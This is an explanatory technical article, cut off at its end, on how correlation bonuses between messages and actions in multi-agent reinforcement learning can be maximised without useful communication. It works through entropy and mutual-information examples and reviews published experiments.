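# Degenerate solutions to rewards for correlation between messages and actions

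## What a message-action correlation reward is and why it is used

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, designers train several programs, called agents, together. Each agent observes part of its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earned more. Designers often add a channel through which the agents can send one another symbols, which have no meaning at first. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes how meaning must emerge through the agents' interactions. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications on getting agents to develop such meaning.

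A message-action correlation reward, or correlation bonus, is a reward for statistical dependence between messages and actions, or between messages and the history behind the actions. It is added to the task reward, which the environment gives for doing the task. The agent that sends a message is the speaker and the agent that receives it is the listener; one agent can be both. Designers add the bonus because agents that learn from the task reward alone often never start using the communication channel. The bonus can lead to a degenerate solution, which is a policy (a rule for choosing actions and messages) that scores high on the bonus while its messages give the listener nothing useful for the task.

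### Why a free channel goes unused

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a nearly minimal example. The speaker sees whether the world is in state A or state B, each with probability one half. The listener sees nothing and must pick the action that matches the state. Both earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Without a channel, the listener guesses, and both average 0.5. With two symbols and a code, which maps situations to messages (for example, the first symbol for A and the second for B), both earn 1 every time.

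Sending a message in this game does not itself reduce the speaker's reward, and nothing requires the speaker to be truthful. Economists call such communication cheap talk. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) traces both the idea and its standard complication, babbling, to Crawford and Sobel's 1982 work. In babbling, the speaker sends symbols unrelated to anything, and the listener ignores them.

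Babbling is an equilibrium because neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The listener has no reason to attend to symbols that carry no information, and the speaker has no reason to report the state to a listener that ignores the report. More generally, Garrido-Merchán shows that every equilibrium of a game without a channel remains an equilibrium when the game gains a channel with no penalty for sending messages. A training run that ends with an uninformative channel may therefore have converged, but to an equilibrium without communication.

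A babbling pair can start to communicate if a slightly informative speaker raises the listener's reward. When two states are equally likely and symbols match the state 51% of the time, a listener that follows them earns 0.51 instead of 0.5, and learning can build on that difference. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this can fail in tasks where a listener that hears nothing has a single best action. If state A comes up 70% of the time, a listener that always answers A earns 0.7, and following the symbols earns more only once they match the state more than 70% of the time. Below that point the listener does best to ignore them, so a slightly informative speaker gets no extra reward.

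Two other things make the problem worse. Designers usually reward some randomness in an agent's choices to keep it exploring, which pushes the speaker's messages back towards noise. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the other, a joint exploration problem in which a speaker that happens on a useful message gets a reward for it only if the listener interprets it correctly and acts on it.

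Eccles and colleagues found that agents often fail to learn to communicate when trained with the task reward alone. In their digit task, the speaker sees one handwritten digit and sends one of 20 messages, and the listener sees another digit and must name the sum. None of the 50 runs learned to communicate, and the average reward stayed at 0.1, which is what agents can get without a communication channel. In a second task, a treasure hunt through tunnels, 28% of runs learned a useful code with the task reward alone.

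In the simulations of *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), a reward-driven learner that starts from complete babbling always escapes it and reaches a median welfare of 0.986, on a scale where 1 is full revelation. It never reaches 1, even when it starts from full revelation. How hard babbling is to escape seems to depend on the task and the learning rule.

Agents are sometimes right to send uninformative messages. Garrido-Merchán restates Crawford and Sobel's theorem for a speaker whose ideal action is always a distance b above the listener's, with the state uniform between 0 and 1. The speaker can report only which of N intervals the state falls in, where N is the largest whole number satisfying 2bN(N − 1) < 1. That allows three intervals at b = 0.05 and two at b = 0.1. From b = 0.25 upwards it allows only one, so the messages carry no information about the state, which is called babbling.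 A bonus that produces more informative messages than the theorem allows has changed the game the agents are playing.

Where the agents' interests do coincide, the case for a bonus is strong. When Eccles and colleagues paid the speaker for messages that vary with what it has seen, 49 of 50 digit runs learned to communicate, and good runs of the treasure hunt rose from 28% to 84%. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid speakers for messages that change what other agents do, in two games about shared resources called Cleanup and Harvest. Those agents learned faster and earned more between them for most of training. In Cleanup the best setting gave the message policy no task reward at all, only the bonus. (They ran five random seeds per setting, so the exact margins deserve less weight than the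 direction.)

### Entropy and mutual information on one small table

Nearly all of these bonuses are versions of one quantity, mutual information. Take a speaker with three messages, x, y and z, that sends one and then goes left or right itself. Over 100 rounds an observer counts:

| Message | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| y | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| z | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

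Entropy, H, is the average uncertainty of a variable. For the action A, it is H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), summed over the possible actions. The unit is bits if the logarithm has base 2 and nats if it is natural. A variable that always takes the same value has zero entropy. Here left and right are equally common, so H(A) = 1 bit.

Conditional entropy, H(A|M), is the uncertainty left in the action once the message M is known. After x or y there is none. After z, which makes up half the rounds, there is still a full bit. The average is ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. Mutual information is the difference, the uncertainty about the action that the message removes:

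I(M;A) = H(A) − H(A|M) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits.

The same number comes out from the other side. The messages have frequencies ¼, ¼ and ½, so H(M) = 1.5 bits. Someone who sees the speaker go left knows that the message was x or z, with even odds, and someone who sees it go right knows that it was y or z, again with even odds. So H(M|A) = 1 bit, and

I(M;A) = H(M) − H(M|A) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits.

Both versions give the same result when calculated exactly. The choice between them matters once the designer drops, reweights or approximates one of the two terms, because an agent can then raise the reward by changing one entropy without the other limiting the gain.

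Mutual information lies between 0 and the smaller of H(A) and H(M). *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) uses this upper bound to put channels of different sizes on one scale. In the table, the upper bound is 1 bit. If the speaker stopped using z and used x and y equally often, it would reach this bound and double its bonus.

A plug-in estimate comes from putting observed frequencies into the formula, as above, so its accuracy is limited by the sample. Conditional mutual information, I(M;A|S), measures how much information the message gives about the action when S is already known, where S might be, for instance, what the listener can see for itself.

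### Signalling and listening

Communication requires one agent to send an informative message and another to act on it, and either can happen without the other. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) named these positive signalling and positive listening, the terms the field now uses. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on its observations or its actions. An agent shows positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour, compared with receiving a blank one. They call both definitions very loose because most agents with a communication channel will meet them to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how strongly an agent meets them.

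In small matrix games, Lowe and colleagues found agents whose messages carried information about their next action but had no effect on the other agent. The agents received no bonus for this correlation, so the failure was in the score used to measure it. But if that score had been used as a reward, agents would have been rewarded for messages that had no effect.

### The forms the bonus takes

Designers differ in what they pair the message with, and in which agent collects.

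| The message goes with | Quantity | Who collects | What the designers estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own next action | I(M;A), "speaker consistency" | The speaker, if anyone; Lowe and colleagues only measure it | How often each message and action occur together |
| The speaker's history X | I(M;X) = H(M) − H(M\|X) | The speaker, in Eccles and colleagues | H(M\|X) exactly, from the speaker's policy; H(M) from its average policy over a batch of play |
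| The listener's action | I(M;A\|S), with S the listener's view | The speaker in Jaques and colleagues; the listener in a second loss of Eccles and colleagues | How far the message moves the listener's action probabilities |
| An action, through a predictor q | Average of log q(a\|m), with or without H(A) | The networks that produce the messages, through a loss term | A second network's probability for the action that occurred |

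The first form is the most literal reading of "message-action correlation", and it is used mainly for measurement. Jaques and colleagues report a normalised variant between 0 and 1. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict an agent's action from its own message, and treats high accuracy as a sign of strong signalling. Neither rewards the agents for the score. The closest method that does use such a reward applies it to goals instead of messages. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) adds β times I(action; goal | state) to an agent's reward, so that the agent's actions reveal its goal when β is positive and conceal it when β is negative.

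The second form rewards messages that carry information about the history behind the actions, which gives the speaker a reason to send informative messages before any listener uses them. *Zero-Shot Generalization using Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Emergent Protocols* (2021) uses a similar reward for mutual information between the concept the speaker must convey and the message it sends.

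For the third form, suppose that the left-right table records the listener's moves instead of the speaker's. Jaques and colleagues compare the listener's action probabilities given the actual message with its probabilities averaged over the messages that the speaker might have sent. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Messages x and y each move the listener from even odds to certainty, so each earns the speaker a reward of 1 bit. Message z leaves the listener's probabilities unchanged and earns 0. Weighted by frequency, the rewards average 0.5 bits, which is again the mutual information. Lowe and colleagues call their version of this measure the causal influence of communication, or CIC, because it is calculated by intervening to change the message and observing how the listener's distribution changes.

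A score that does not condition on S can miss perfect communication. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, one agent always announces its next move truthfully and the other always picks the best response, but the payoffs are new in every round. The same announcement therefore leads to left half the time and right half the time. Pooled over rounds, message and action look independent, and the expected score is zero. Conditioning on each round's payoffs reveals the dependence. Several later designs condition in this way. *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) adds a weighted I(listener's action; message | grid) to the reward at each step, where the grid is the scene in front of the listener. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (2019) trains the message encoder on a bound of the same kind, conditioning on the listener's history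 and the messages it receives from all other agents.

Researchers disagree about whether this third form prevents degenerate solutions by itself. Jaques and colleagues argue that it does, because their listener's action policy learns only from task reward. The listener will therefore respond to a message only if the message helps, so the speaker can gain influence only by being useful. Eccles and colleagues tried the same bonus in their digit task and got 0 good runs out of 50. Their explanation is that for any fixed listener, the most influential message does not depend on what the speaker has seen, so the bonus does not push the speaker to say different things in different situations. Garrido-Merchán adds that if the listener ignores every message, then every message has zero influence, so babbling remains an equilibrium even with the bonus. The argument of Jaques and colleagues seems right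 for a listener that has already learned which messages help it, but it does little to explain how the speaker and listener reach that point.

The fourth form avoids computing H(A|M) directly, which is impractical when messages are long vectors. A predictor q guesses the action from the message, and its average log-probability for the true action can never exceed −H(A|M), whatever q is. Hence

I(M;A) ≥ H(A) + average of log q(a|m).

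*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this inequality, the Barber-Agakov bound, and estimates the log-probability from sampled batches. On the left-right table, an ideal predictor averages −0.5 bits, and adding H(A) = 1 gives the exact mutual information, 0.5 bits. A predictor that always gives even odds averages −1 bit, which lowers the bound to 0 even though the messages are the same, so the bonus depends partly on the predictor's accuracy.

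### High correlation, nothing useful said

Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most policies that maximise their biases do not lead to high reward. They intend the bonuses to get agents to use the channel at all, after which the task reward is supposed to take over.

Their digit task shows how wide the gap can be in theory. Suppose the bonus is the mutual information between the message and what the speaker has seen. A speaker that reports the digit, using one message for each of ten roughly equally common digits, gets a bonus of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A speaker that instead reports the slant of the handwriting, in 20 equally common steps, gets log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, the most that 20 messages allow. The bonus is a full bit higher for the slant code, even though the listener needs the digit and learns almost nothing about it from the slant. Only the task reward favours the digit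 code. This comparison follows from the formula; in the experiments, where the task reward also counted, the signalling bonus nearly always led to a working code.

Correlation is also a weaker property than honesty. A message can be called honest or false only if the two sides agree on what it means, and the calculation of mutual information doesn't use any agreed meaning. Swapping x and y throughout the left-right table leaves the mutual information at 0.5 bits. If the original speaker is paired with a new partner that learned elsewhere to read x as "right" and y as "left", the partner will expect the wrong move every time the speaker sends x or y, but the speaker's consistency score will not change.

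Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about the two-state game, where the reversed code is as good an equilibrium as the original, so separate training runs will generally end up with incompatible languages. A measure of honesty can also give a code and its reverse the same score. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a sender's honesty as |φ(1|S) − φ(1|W)|, the absolute difference between its probabilities of sending signal 1 in two states, S and W. A sender that always sends 1 in S and never in W scores 1, and so does a sender that always sends 1 in W and never in S.

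A reversed code does no harm between partners who trained together, since the listener has learned it too. It causes problems when the listener did not train with the speaker, when a human reads the messages by their apparent meaning, or when the speaker gains by misleading. On the last case, Jaques and colleagues note that agents in their games meet repeatedly, so an unreliable speaker loses influence over time, but they caution that this may not hold in one-shot interactions.

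Agents can earn a correlation bonus without useful communication in four broad ways. First, an agent can vary its actions so little that they are easy to predict whatever the messages contain, which is enough if the bonus rewards only predictability. Second, a speaker can send messages that closely track the action but repeat what the listener could already see or work out. Third, the agents can inflate one of the entropy terms or exploit the estimator's errors, which raises the computed value without adding useful information. Fourth, a speaker and listener that both gain from the bonus can settle on a private convention in which messages change actions just to earn the bonus, with no benefit to the task.

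## Earning the bonus with constant or nearly constant actions

Whether a correlation bonus rewards an agent for always taking the same action depends mostly on how the bonus treats the action entropy H(A). Full mutual information, H(A) − H(A|M), gives such an agent no bonus because both terms are zero when the action never changes. Lowe and colleagues give this as one advantage of using plain mutual information for speaker consistency, since an agent with a deterministic policy that ignores its observations scores 0. Bonuses that omit H(A) or divide by it do not guarantee a score of 0 for constant actions.

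### What a bonus without H(A) pays for

The predictor form of the bonus rests on the Barber-Agakov bound, H(A) plus the average of log q(a|m). *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) includes a proof that this bound equals the mutual information only when the predictor q gives the true conditional probabilities. Suppose that a designer drops H(A) and pays for the average log-probability alone. With an ideal predictor that average is −H(A|M), and because H(A|M) = H(A) − I(M;A),

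average of log q(a|m) = I(M;A) − H(A).

So the shortened bonus subtracts one bit for every bit of variety in the agent's actions. Making the agent's messages one bit more informative raises the bonus as much as making its actions one bit less varied.

The second way is easier to learn. Early in training, an agent might send one of four symbols and take one of four actions, all at random. Its average log-probability is then −2 bits. If it starts taking one action 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the average rises to −1.36 bits, although the messages are still noise. To gain as much by communicating, the agent would have to keep all four actions equally common and follow each symbol with a different action 70% of the time. That requires the message policy and the action policy to change together, so a learner will probably start favouring one action first.

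A correct policy can even earn less than a constant one. In the digit task of Eccles and colleagues, where the listener names the sum of two digits, a predictor that sees only the message faces ten equally likely sums, so perfect play earns −log₂ 10, or about −3.3 bits. A listener that answers "9" every time earns 0 bits and is right 10% of the time. If a right answer pays 1, the constant answer wins overall once the bonus has a weight above 0.9/3.32, about 0.27 per bit. Full mutual information ranks the two policies correctly, with about 0.7 bits for perfect play and 0 for the constant answer. (Eccles and colleagues did not train with the log-probability bonus, so this is arithmetic on their task and not a result.)

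Without the entropy term, the reward is still a lower bound on mutual information, because entropy over discrete actions is never negative. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* uses this argument to justify omitting the term, though its communication loss updates only the message encoder. The argument doesn't show how an agent will raise the bound. Omitting the entropy is harmless when the agent cannot change it. For example, *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) rewards only log q(z|s), where z is a variable that selects a behaviour and s is the resulting state, but it holds the entropy of z constant. The entropy of an agent's own actions is not fixed in this way.

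### Three policies under the same scores

The differences between the scores are easiest to see on three policies, each with four symbols and four actions available.

| Policy | H(A) | I(M;A) | Average log q(a\|m), ideal predictor | I(M;A) ÷ average of H(A) and H(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols, always the same action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A rare action 1% of the time, announced by its own symbol; otherwise one common action and one common symbol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
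| Four equally common actions, one symbol each | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

For the rare-action policy, H(A) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits. The symbol removes all of this uncertainty, so the mutual information is also 0.08 bits. The log-probability bonus is at its maximum of 0 in every row. An agent that has settled on one action with random symbols therefore cannot increase this bonus, and only the task reward can move it towards the policy in the last row.

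The last column divides mutual information by the average of the action entropy and the message entropy. *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone, 2020) uses this ratio to measure how consistently agents speak and listen. Random symbols correctly score 0. But the rare-action policy scores 1, the same as a policy that conveys about 25 times as much information, because its tiny mutual information is divided by an equally tiny entropy. In a batch of 100 rounds, that score would typically depend on a single use of the rare action. Dividing by the largest possible entropy, log₂ 4 = 2 bits, avoids this problem. The scores become 0, 0.04 and 1, which keeps the policies in order of mutual information because the divisor is the same for all of them.

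Jaques and colleagues also divide by a maximum entropy in their speaker-consistency score, but they apply it to a different quantity. For one speaker, the score is

½ [ average over messages m of (1 − H(A|M=m)/H_max) + average over actions a of (1 − H(M|A=a)/H_max) ].

(The paper's formula uses sums, but its stated range of 0 to 1 for the score requires averages.) The first half measures how well each message predicts the action, and the second measures how well each action predicts the message.

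The agent that sends random symbols and always takes the same action scores 0.5, although the mutual information between its symbols and actions is zero. Its action is the same after every symbol, so H(A|M=m) is 0 and the first half of the score is at its maximum. That action occurs with all four symbols equally often, so the second half is zero. This calculation leaves out the three actions the agent never takes. Code that stored them as rows of zeros would compute zero entropy for each, treat them as perfectly consistent, and return 0.875. An agent that also sent the same symbol every time would score 1 over the symbol and action it uses.

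Rearranging the formula shows where the extra score comes from. With averages weighted by frequency, it equals

I(M;A)/H_max + ½ [ (H_max − H(A)) + (H_max − H(M)) ] / H_max.

The second part rewards lack of variety in actions and messages. The rare-action policy scores 1, of which 0.04 comes from information and 0.96 from lack of variety.

Jaques and colleagues used this score only to measure agents, not to train them, so they give no evidence that any agent exploited it. They report that agents trained with the influence bonus score higher than the baseline, which they interpret as more meaningful communication. They may be right, but less varied behaviour would also raise the score. Their other two measures are plain mutual information between one agent's symbol or action and another agent's next action, which a constant agent cannot raise.

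### Near-constant behaviour in training

The clearest observed case of a good score from uniform actions involves no messages. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains teammates to predict one another's actions and to be predictable in turn, and tracks the prediction error. The error is small at the start of training because freshly initialised networks output actions and predictions close to zero. It becomes a more serious penalty after about 1,000 episodes, as the actions grow, and rises again around episode 8,000, when the agents begin to master the task. The agents therefore score well on prediction while doing almost nothing, but they start in that state rather than learning it, and they leave it because the task reward soon outweighs the prediction term.

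*Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a correlation bonus. In its maze, the speaker knows which of two exits is correct, and the listener, in another room, has to leave by it. The speaker can move in four directions, wait, or send one of two hints. The hints reach the listener only if both agents stand in working phone booths. The right exit gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives -0.5, so guessing averages 0.25.

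An added reward for the mutual information between the speaker's action and the listener's observation is meant to get the speaker to the booth. The calculation for each state covers every action available there, regardless of which one the speaker then takes. At the booth, if the seven actions are weighted equally, the listener sees the first hint with probability 1/7, the second with probability 1/7 and no hint with probability 5/7, so the mutual information is about 1.15 bits. The speaker receives the same bonus whether it sends a hint or waits, so it can stand in the booth, never send anything, and earn the full bonus at every step.

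Lo and colleagues infer this weakness from the formula. In training, they observed a similar failure under a cruder bonus. Two variants gave the agents a flat reward whenever both were in working booths. Those agents found the booth, but once there they preferred actions that kept them in it, including some of the ordinary ones, and used the two hints unevenly.

The paper's remedy is a second information term, added to the training loss and computed from the speaker's own action probabilities. A speaker that always waits earns 0 from this term, and one that uses the two hints equally earns 1 bit. The earlier figure was higher because silence counted as a third signal. With both terms, the speaker reached the booth in the fewest possible steps and then preferred the two hints equally. No baseline found the booth within the 20-step limit, including one that used the influence bonus of Jaques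 and colleagues. In a second stage, the agents learned what the hints should mean through a method that passes the listener's error back to the speaker. They then earned well over 0.25 on average, while the baseline agents kept guessing.

The results are clearer evidence for combining the per-state reward with the added loss than for the loss itself. When Lo and colleagues removed all the information terms, the agents went back to guessing, but this removed both the reward and the loss, so it doesn't separate their effects. The flat-bonus variants also differ from the full method in both the reward and the loss. The averages come from only four random seeds. The method also needs a simulator, exact beliefs about hidden states, and a switch between stages that the designer sets by hand.

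Agents can also use the hints without communicating. During the first stage, the speaker prefers both hints equally whichever exit is correct, so its messages carry no information about the exit even though the information term is high. Lo and colleagues intend this, because they want the agents to find the channel before they settle on a code. Their loss therefore corrects constant behaviour, but the task reward must determine the content of the messages.

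Nearly constant behaviour was also useful in one case. In a run of the Cleanup game without a separate message channel, Jaques and colleagues trained one agent to influence the others through its movements. It moved only when it was going for an apple and otherwise stood still, so a neighbour that could not see the apple could infer from whether the agent moved whether one was there. An alarm works the same way, and the rare-action policy in the table may be exactly right if the event it announces happens 1% of the time. Its 0.08 bits measure how much uncertainty there was to remove and don't reflect how important it was to remove it.

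### Keeping the entropy term

The most direct fix is to make the bonus log q(a|m) − log p(a), where p(a) is how often the agent takes the action overall. The average of −log p(a) is H(A), so this restores the missing term. Under the rare-action policy, the rare action now earns log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, each time, and the common one earns about 0.01 bits. This gives the agent a strong reason to take the rare action more often, and the difference in bonus shrinks as the frequencies even out.

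This works only if the predictor has learned which action goes with the message. The bonus for an action is positive only when the predictor, having seen the message, gives the action a higher probability than its overall frequency. A new action can therefore lower the agent's reward at first. For example, if the predictor has hardly ever seen the rare symbol and gives the rare action a probability of 0.1%, taking that action lowers the reward by 3.3 bits.

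Experiments with single agents suggest that this risk is real. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) gives an agent the same form of reward for choosing skills, or patterns of behaviour, that a predictor can recognise from the final state. The reward keeps the entropy term, and the agent learns how often to choose each skill. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues ran this method on a simulated running robot in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), and it quickly narrowed to a handful of skills. They explain that the method samples the more diverse skills more often, so only those get enough training to improve. Their own method picks skills uniformly at random and keeps all of them in use.

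*Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) shows that sampling skills unevenly does not always lead to collapse. Its selection rule did not collapse in three environments with 20 skills and five seeds each, and a temperature setting controlled how many skills stayed in use. Neither this rule nor uniform random sampling transfers easily to actions, though. A designer can pick skills at random because no task depends on the choice, but an agent forced to use all its actions equally often would fail at most tasks.

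With continuous actions, keeping the entropy term creates the opposite risk, that actions vary too much. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, keep H(A) in their bound and warn that maximising it can be ill-posed, since the variance in Gaussian models can grow without limit. They constrain the entropy to prevent this.

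### Paying for varied actions

A designer can instead leave the log-probability bonus as it is and add a separate reward for action entropy. If the first has weight β and the second weight α, the total is

β I(M;A) − (β − α) H(A).

When α = β, the bonus is again mutual information. If α is smaller than β, the agent is still penalized for varying its actions. If α is larger, the agent gets some reward for acting at random, whether or not its messages predict its actions.

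Designers commonly use a different entropy bonus. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives the standard maximum-entropy objective, which adds αH(A|S) to the reward and so trades expected return against randomness in each state. An agent that always takes the right action, a different one in each of four equally common states, has H(A) = 2 bits but H(A|S) = 0. It gets no bonus, while an agent that picks at random in every state gets the maximum.

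The loss in task performance can be large. Suppose that one of four actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, with entropy measured in nats. The best policy under the standard objective takes the rewarded action with probability e^(1/α)/(e^(1/α) + 3), which is over 99.9% at α = 0.1, but 71% at α = 0.5 and 48% at α = 1.

Designers normally keep entropy weights far too small to offset a strong correlation bonus. In the best communication settings of Jaques and colleagues, the general entropy weight is about 0.003 in Cleanup and 0.002 in Harvest, while the influence bonus has weights of about 2.8 and 4.8. Their influence bonus uses a different formula and does not train the action policy directly, so it did not cause this problem. But if a designer gave the action policy a log-probability bonus with a weight that large, an ordinary entropy bonus for exploration would hardly slow the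 drift towards one action.

Dubova and colleagues instead penalize actions that an agent uses too often overall. Their agents earn a reward when the speaker's and listener's actions match, so a pair could earn it without messages by always choosing the same action. To prevent this, they add min(0, ¼ − p̂) to the reward for each action, where p̂ is that action's share of the agent's last 100 choices. An agent that never varies loses 0.75 per step, and one that uses all four actions equally loses nothing. Unlike an entropy bonus on each state, this penalty lets an agent be certain about what to do in any given round.

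Some of their agents met the diversity requirement without coordinating well. In groups of ten where agents interacted mostly with close neighbours, actions were more varied than in well-connected groups, but actions and messages were much less coordinated. Dubova and colleagues conclude that these agents overfitted to the diversity part of the reward and failed to coordinate through the channel. The same groups had the highest scores on the consistency ratio that divides by average entropy. An agent can avoid the penalty by rotating through its actions, because its inputs include how often it has recently taken each one, but the paper does not report that the agents did exactly this.

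### Keeping the bonus away from the action policy

If the bonus never updates the action policy, an agent cannot learn to earn it by making its actions constant or nearly constant. Jaques and colleagues do not use their influence bonus to train the action policy. For a bonus on the speaker's own actions, this comes close to the condition under which dropping H(A) is harmless, because the task determines the action entropy and the speaker can increase the bonus only by changing its messages.

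The separation in their network is incomplete because the action and message policies share a recurrent layer. Training the message policy therefore also changes features that the action policy uses. They scale the message loss down to about 7%, which presumably limits this effect. Another drawback is that a bonus that cannot change actions cannot teach an agent to go somewhere or to respond to messages. It would not help in the phone-booth maze, where the speaker has to walk to the booth first.

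Separating the policies offers less protection when the bonus depends on the listener's actions, because the speaker can influence those through its messages. Suppose a listener has learned to match four symbols to four actions. It takes the matching action 99% of the time for one symbol and 80% of the time for the other three, with its errors spread evenly. A speaker that uses all four symbols equally earns an average log-probability of −0.80 bits. If it sends only the reliable symbol, it earns −0.10, and the listener ends up taking one action almost every time, even though the bonus was never used to train the listener's policy. With H(A) restored, the four symbols earn 1.19 bits and the single symbol earns 0. Separating the policies is therefore useful alongside the full formula but doesn't work well in place of it.

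## Messages that repeat what the listener could already predict

Restoring H(A) to the bonus stops an agent from earning it with one constant action. But I(M;A) depends only on the message and the action, not on what the listener already knows, so an agent earns the same bonus for repeating what the listener could predict as for sending new information.

Suppose both agents watch a fair coin land. The speaker sends one symbol for heads and another for tails, then goes left on heads and right on tails. Its action has an entropy of 1 bit and the message removes all of it, so I(M;A) = 1 bit, the most that two actions allow. But the listener saw the coin too. If S stands for the coin, then

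I(M;A|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|M,S) = 0 − 0 = 0.

The coin already settles the action, so the message adds nothing to what the listener knew. The speaker still collects the full bonus.

### Consistent messages in the matrix games

Lowe and colleagues showed that trained agents can end up in a similar position without being rewarded for it. In their games, each agent has a payoff matrix that gives its reward for every combination of actions. Both agents see both matrices, and their interests only partly overlap. One agent sends a symbol, the other sees it and sends one back, and then both act at once. Each agent has 2, 4 or 8 actions, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols available respectively.

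The agents learn by REINFORCE, a basic method that makes a choice more likely when it led to more reward than expected. The reward from the matrices, plus the usual small bonus for randomness, trains both actions and messages. Training includes no reward for speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.

The agents never learned to communicate in games whose payoffs stayed the same in every round. Each agent settled on a single action when the agents had some common interest, and cycled through its actions in zero-sum games. One of the fixed games was Battle of the Sexes, in which each agent prefers a different event but both would rather go together than apart. Speaker consistency was 0.000 in this game, even though communication seems useful there. The average reward was 1.5, which is what a pair gets by always meeting at the same event,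 so the agents had a convention and did not need messages.

Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs each round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, so the best action kept changing. This time the agents showed consistency, which was 0.187 in the 2×2 games, compared with 0.001 when they sent symbols at random. In a plot of one pair's policies, one agent seemed to announce its next move clearly. Both results are usually taken as signs of communication.

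To test this, Lowe and colleagues replaced every message during training with a random symbol before either agent saw it, so the original messages could not affect the other agent or the learning. They also tried leaving the message output untrained, and giving each agent separate networks for actions and messages.

| Training condition | Consistency, 2×2 | Consistency, 4×4 | Consistency, 8×8 | Reward, 2×2 |
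|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Message output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

Scrambling made no detectable difference to consistency. The rewards are also the same within their margins of error, so agents with seven times the consistency earned no more from the game. (The scores appear to be in nats, because the message entropy reported for random symbols in the smallest games, 1.386, is ln 4. On that scale 0.202 is about 29% of the maximum for two actions, ln 2 or 0.693.)

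Lowe and colleagues also trained a second network, called a probe, to predict an agent's action from what its opponent could see. Removing the message from the probe's input did not significantly reduce its accuracy. As in the coin example, the message added little to what the listener could already predict, in this case from the visible payoffs. The redundancy may be partly a result of the unused channel, though, since a speaker has no reason to send more informative messages if the listener ignores them.

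In the scrambled condition, the agent draws its original message and its action independently once the payoffs and the replacement symbols are fixed. The mutual information conditional on everything the listener sees is therefore exactly zero, while the unconditional score is 0.198. The zero follows from the set-up; Lowe and colleagues did not report a conditional score for the speaker's own actions.

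### Why the messages matched the actions

The messages matched the actions because both came from the same network. Each agent passed the payoffs through two shared layers, then used one linear output layer to produce the action and another to produce the message. For the agent to choose well, the shared layers had to sort the payoffs by which action was best. When Lowe and colleagues plotted the last shared layer for 100 games, the inputs fell into groups by action. Almost any message output layer attached to that layer will separate these groups to some degree, even if its weights are random.

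A toy example shows how large the effect can be. The shared layers reduce the payoffs to one number, +1 when the agent should go left and −1 when it should go right, with both equally common. The message layer multiplies this number by a weight for each of four symbols, and each symbol's probability is proportional to the exponential of the result. With arbitrary, untrained weights of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, the agent sends the first symbol 51% of the time before going left and 7% of the time before going right. The mutual information is 0.24 nats, a little above the 0.171 measured for untrained message outputs.

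Separate networks removed most of the consistency. Lowe and colleagues write that it disappears completely, which slightly overstates the result. In the 4×4 games, the score was still 0.124, about a quarter of the normal score and well above the 0.008 for random symbols. This is probably because the message network still reads the payoffs that decide the action, so messages that vary with the payoffs will often correlate somewhat with the action.

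The pattern also held in 2×2 games when the agents remembered the previous five rounds and learned by a different method, A2C. Consistency was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the same thing could happen wherever actions and messages share layers, but they don't claim that it is common. Actions and messages share a recurrent layer in Jaques and colleagues' agents, so some of the consistency measured in that study could be the same by-product. The higher rewards in that study are separate evidence that the messages had an effect.

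None of this is an exploit, because the agents received no bonus for consistency between messages and actions. But a speaker with shared layers already starts at about 0.2 nats without a bonus. If a designer rewarded consistency, the speaker could raise this score to 0.693 in the 2×2 games by sharpening its message output until each action had its own symbols. A listener that can predict the action from the payoffs would still learn nothing. This prediction follows from the formula, but Lowe and colleagues did not test it. The agents would not need to change their actions, so keeping the bonus away from the action policy would not prevent the problem.

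### Measuring whether the listener responds

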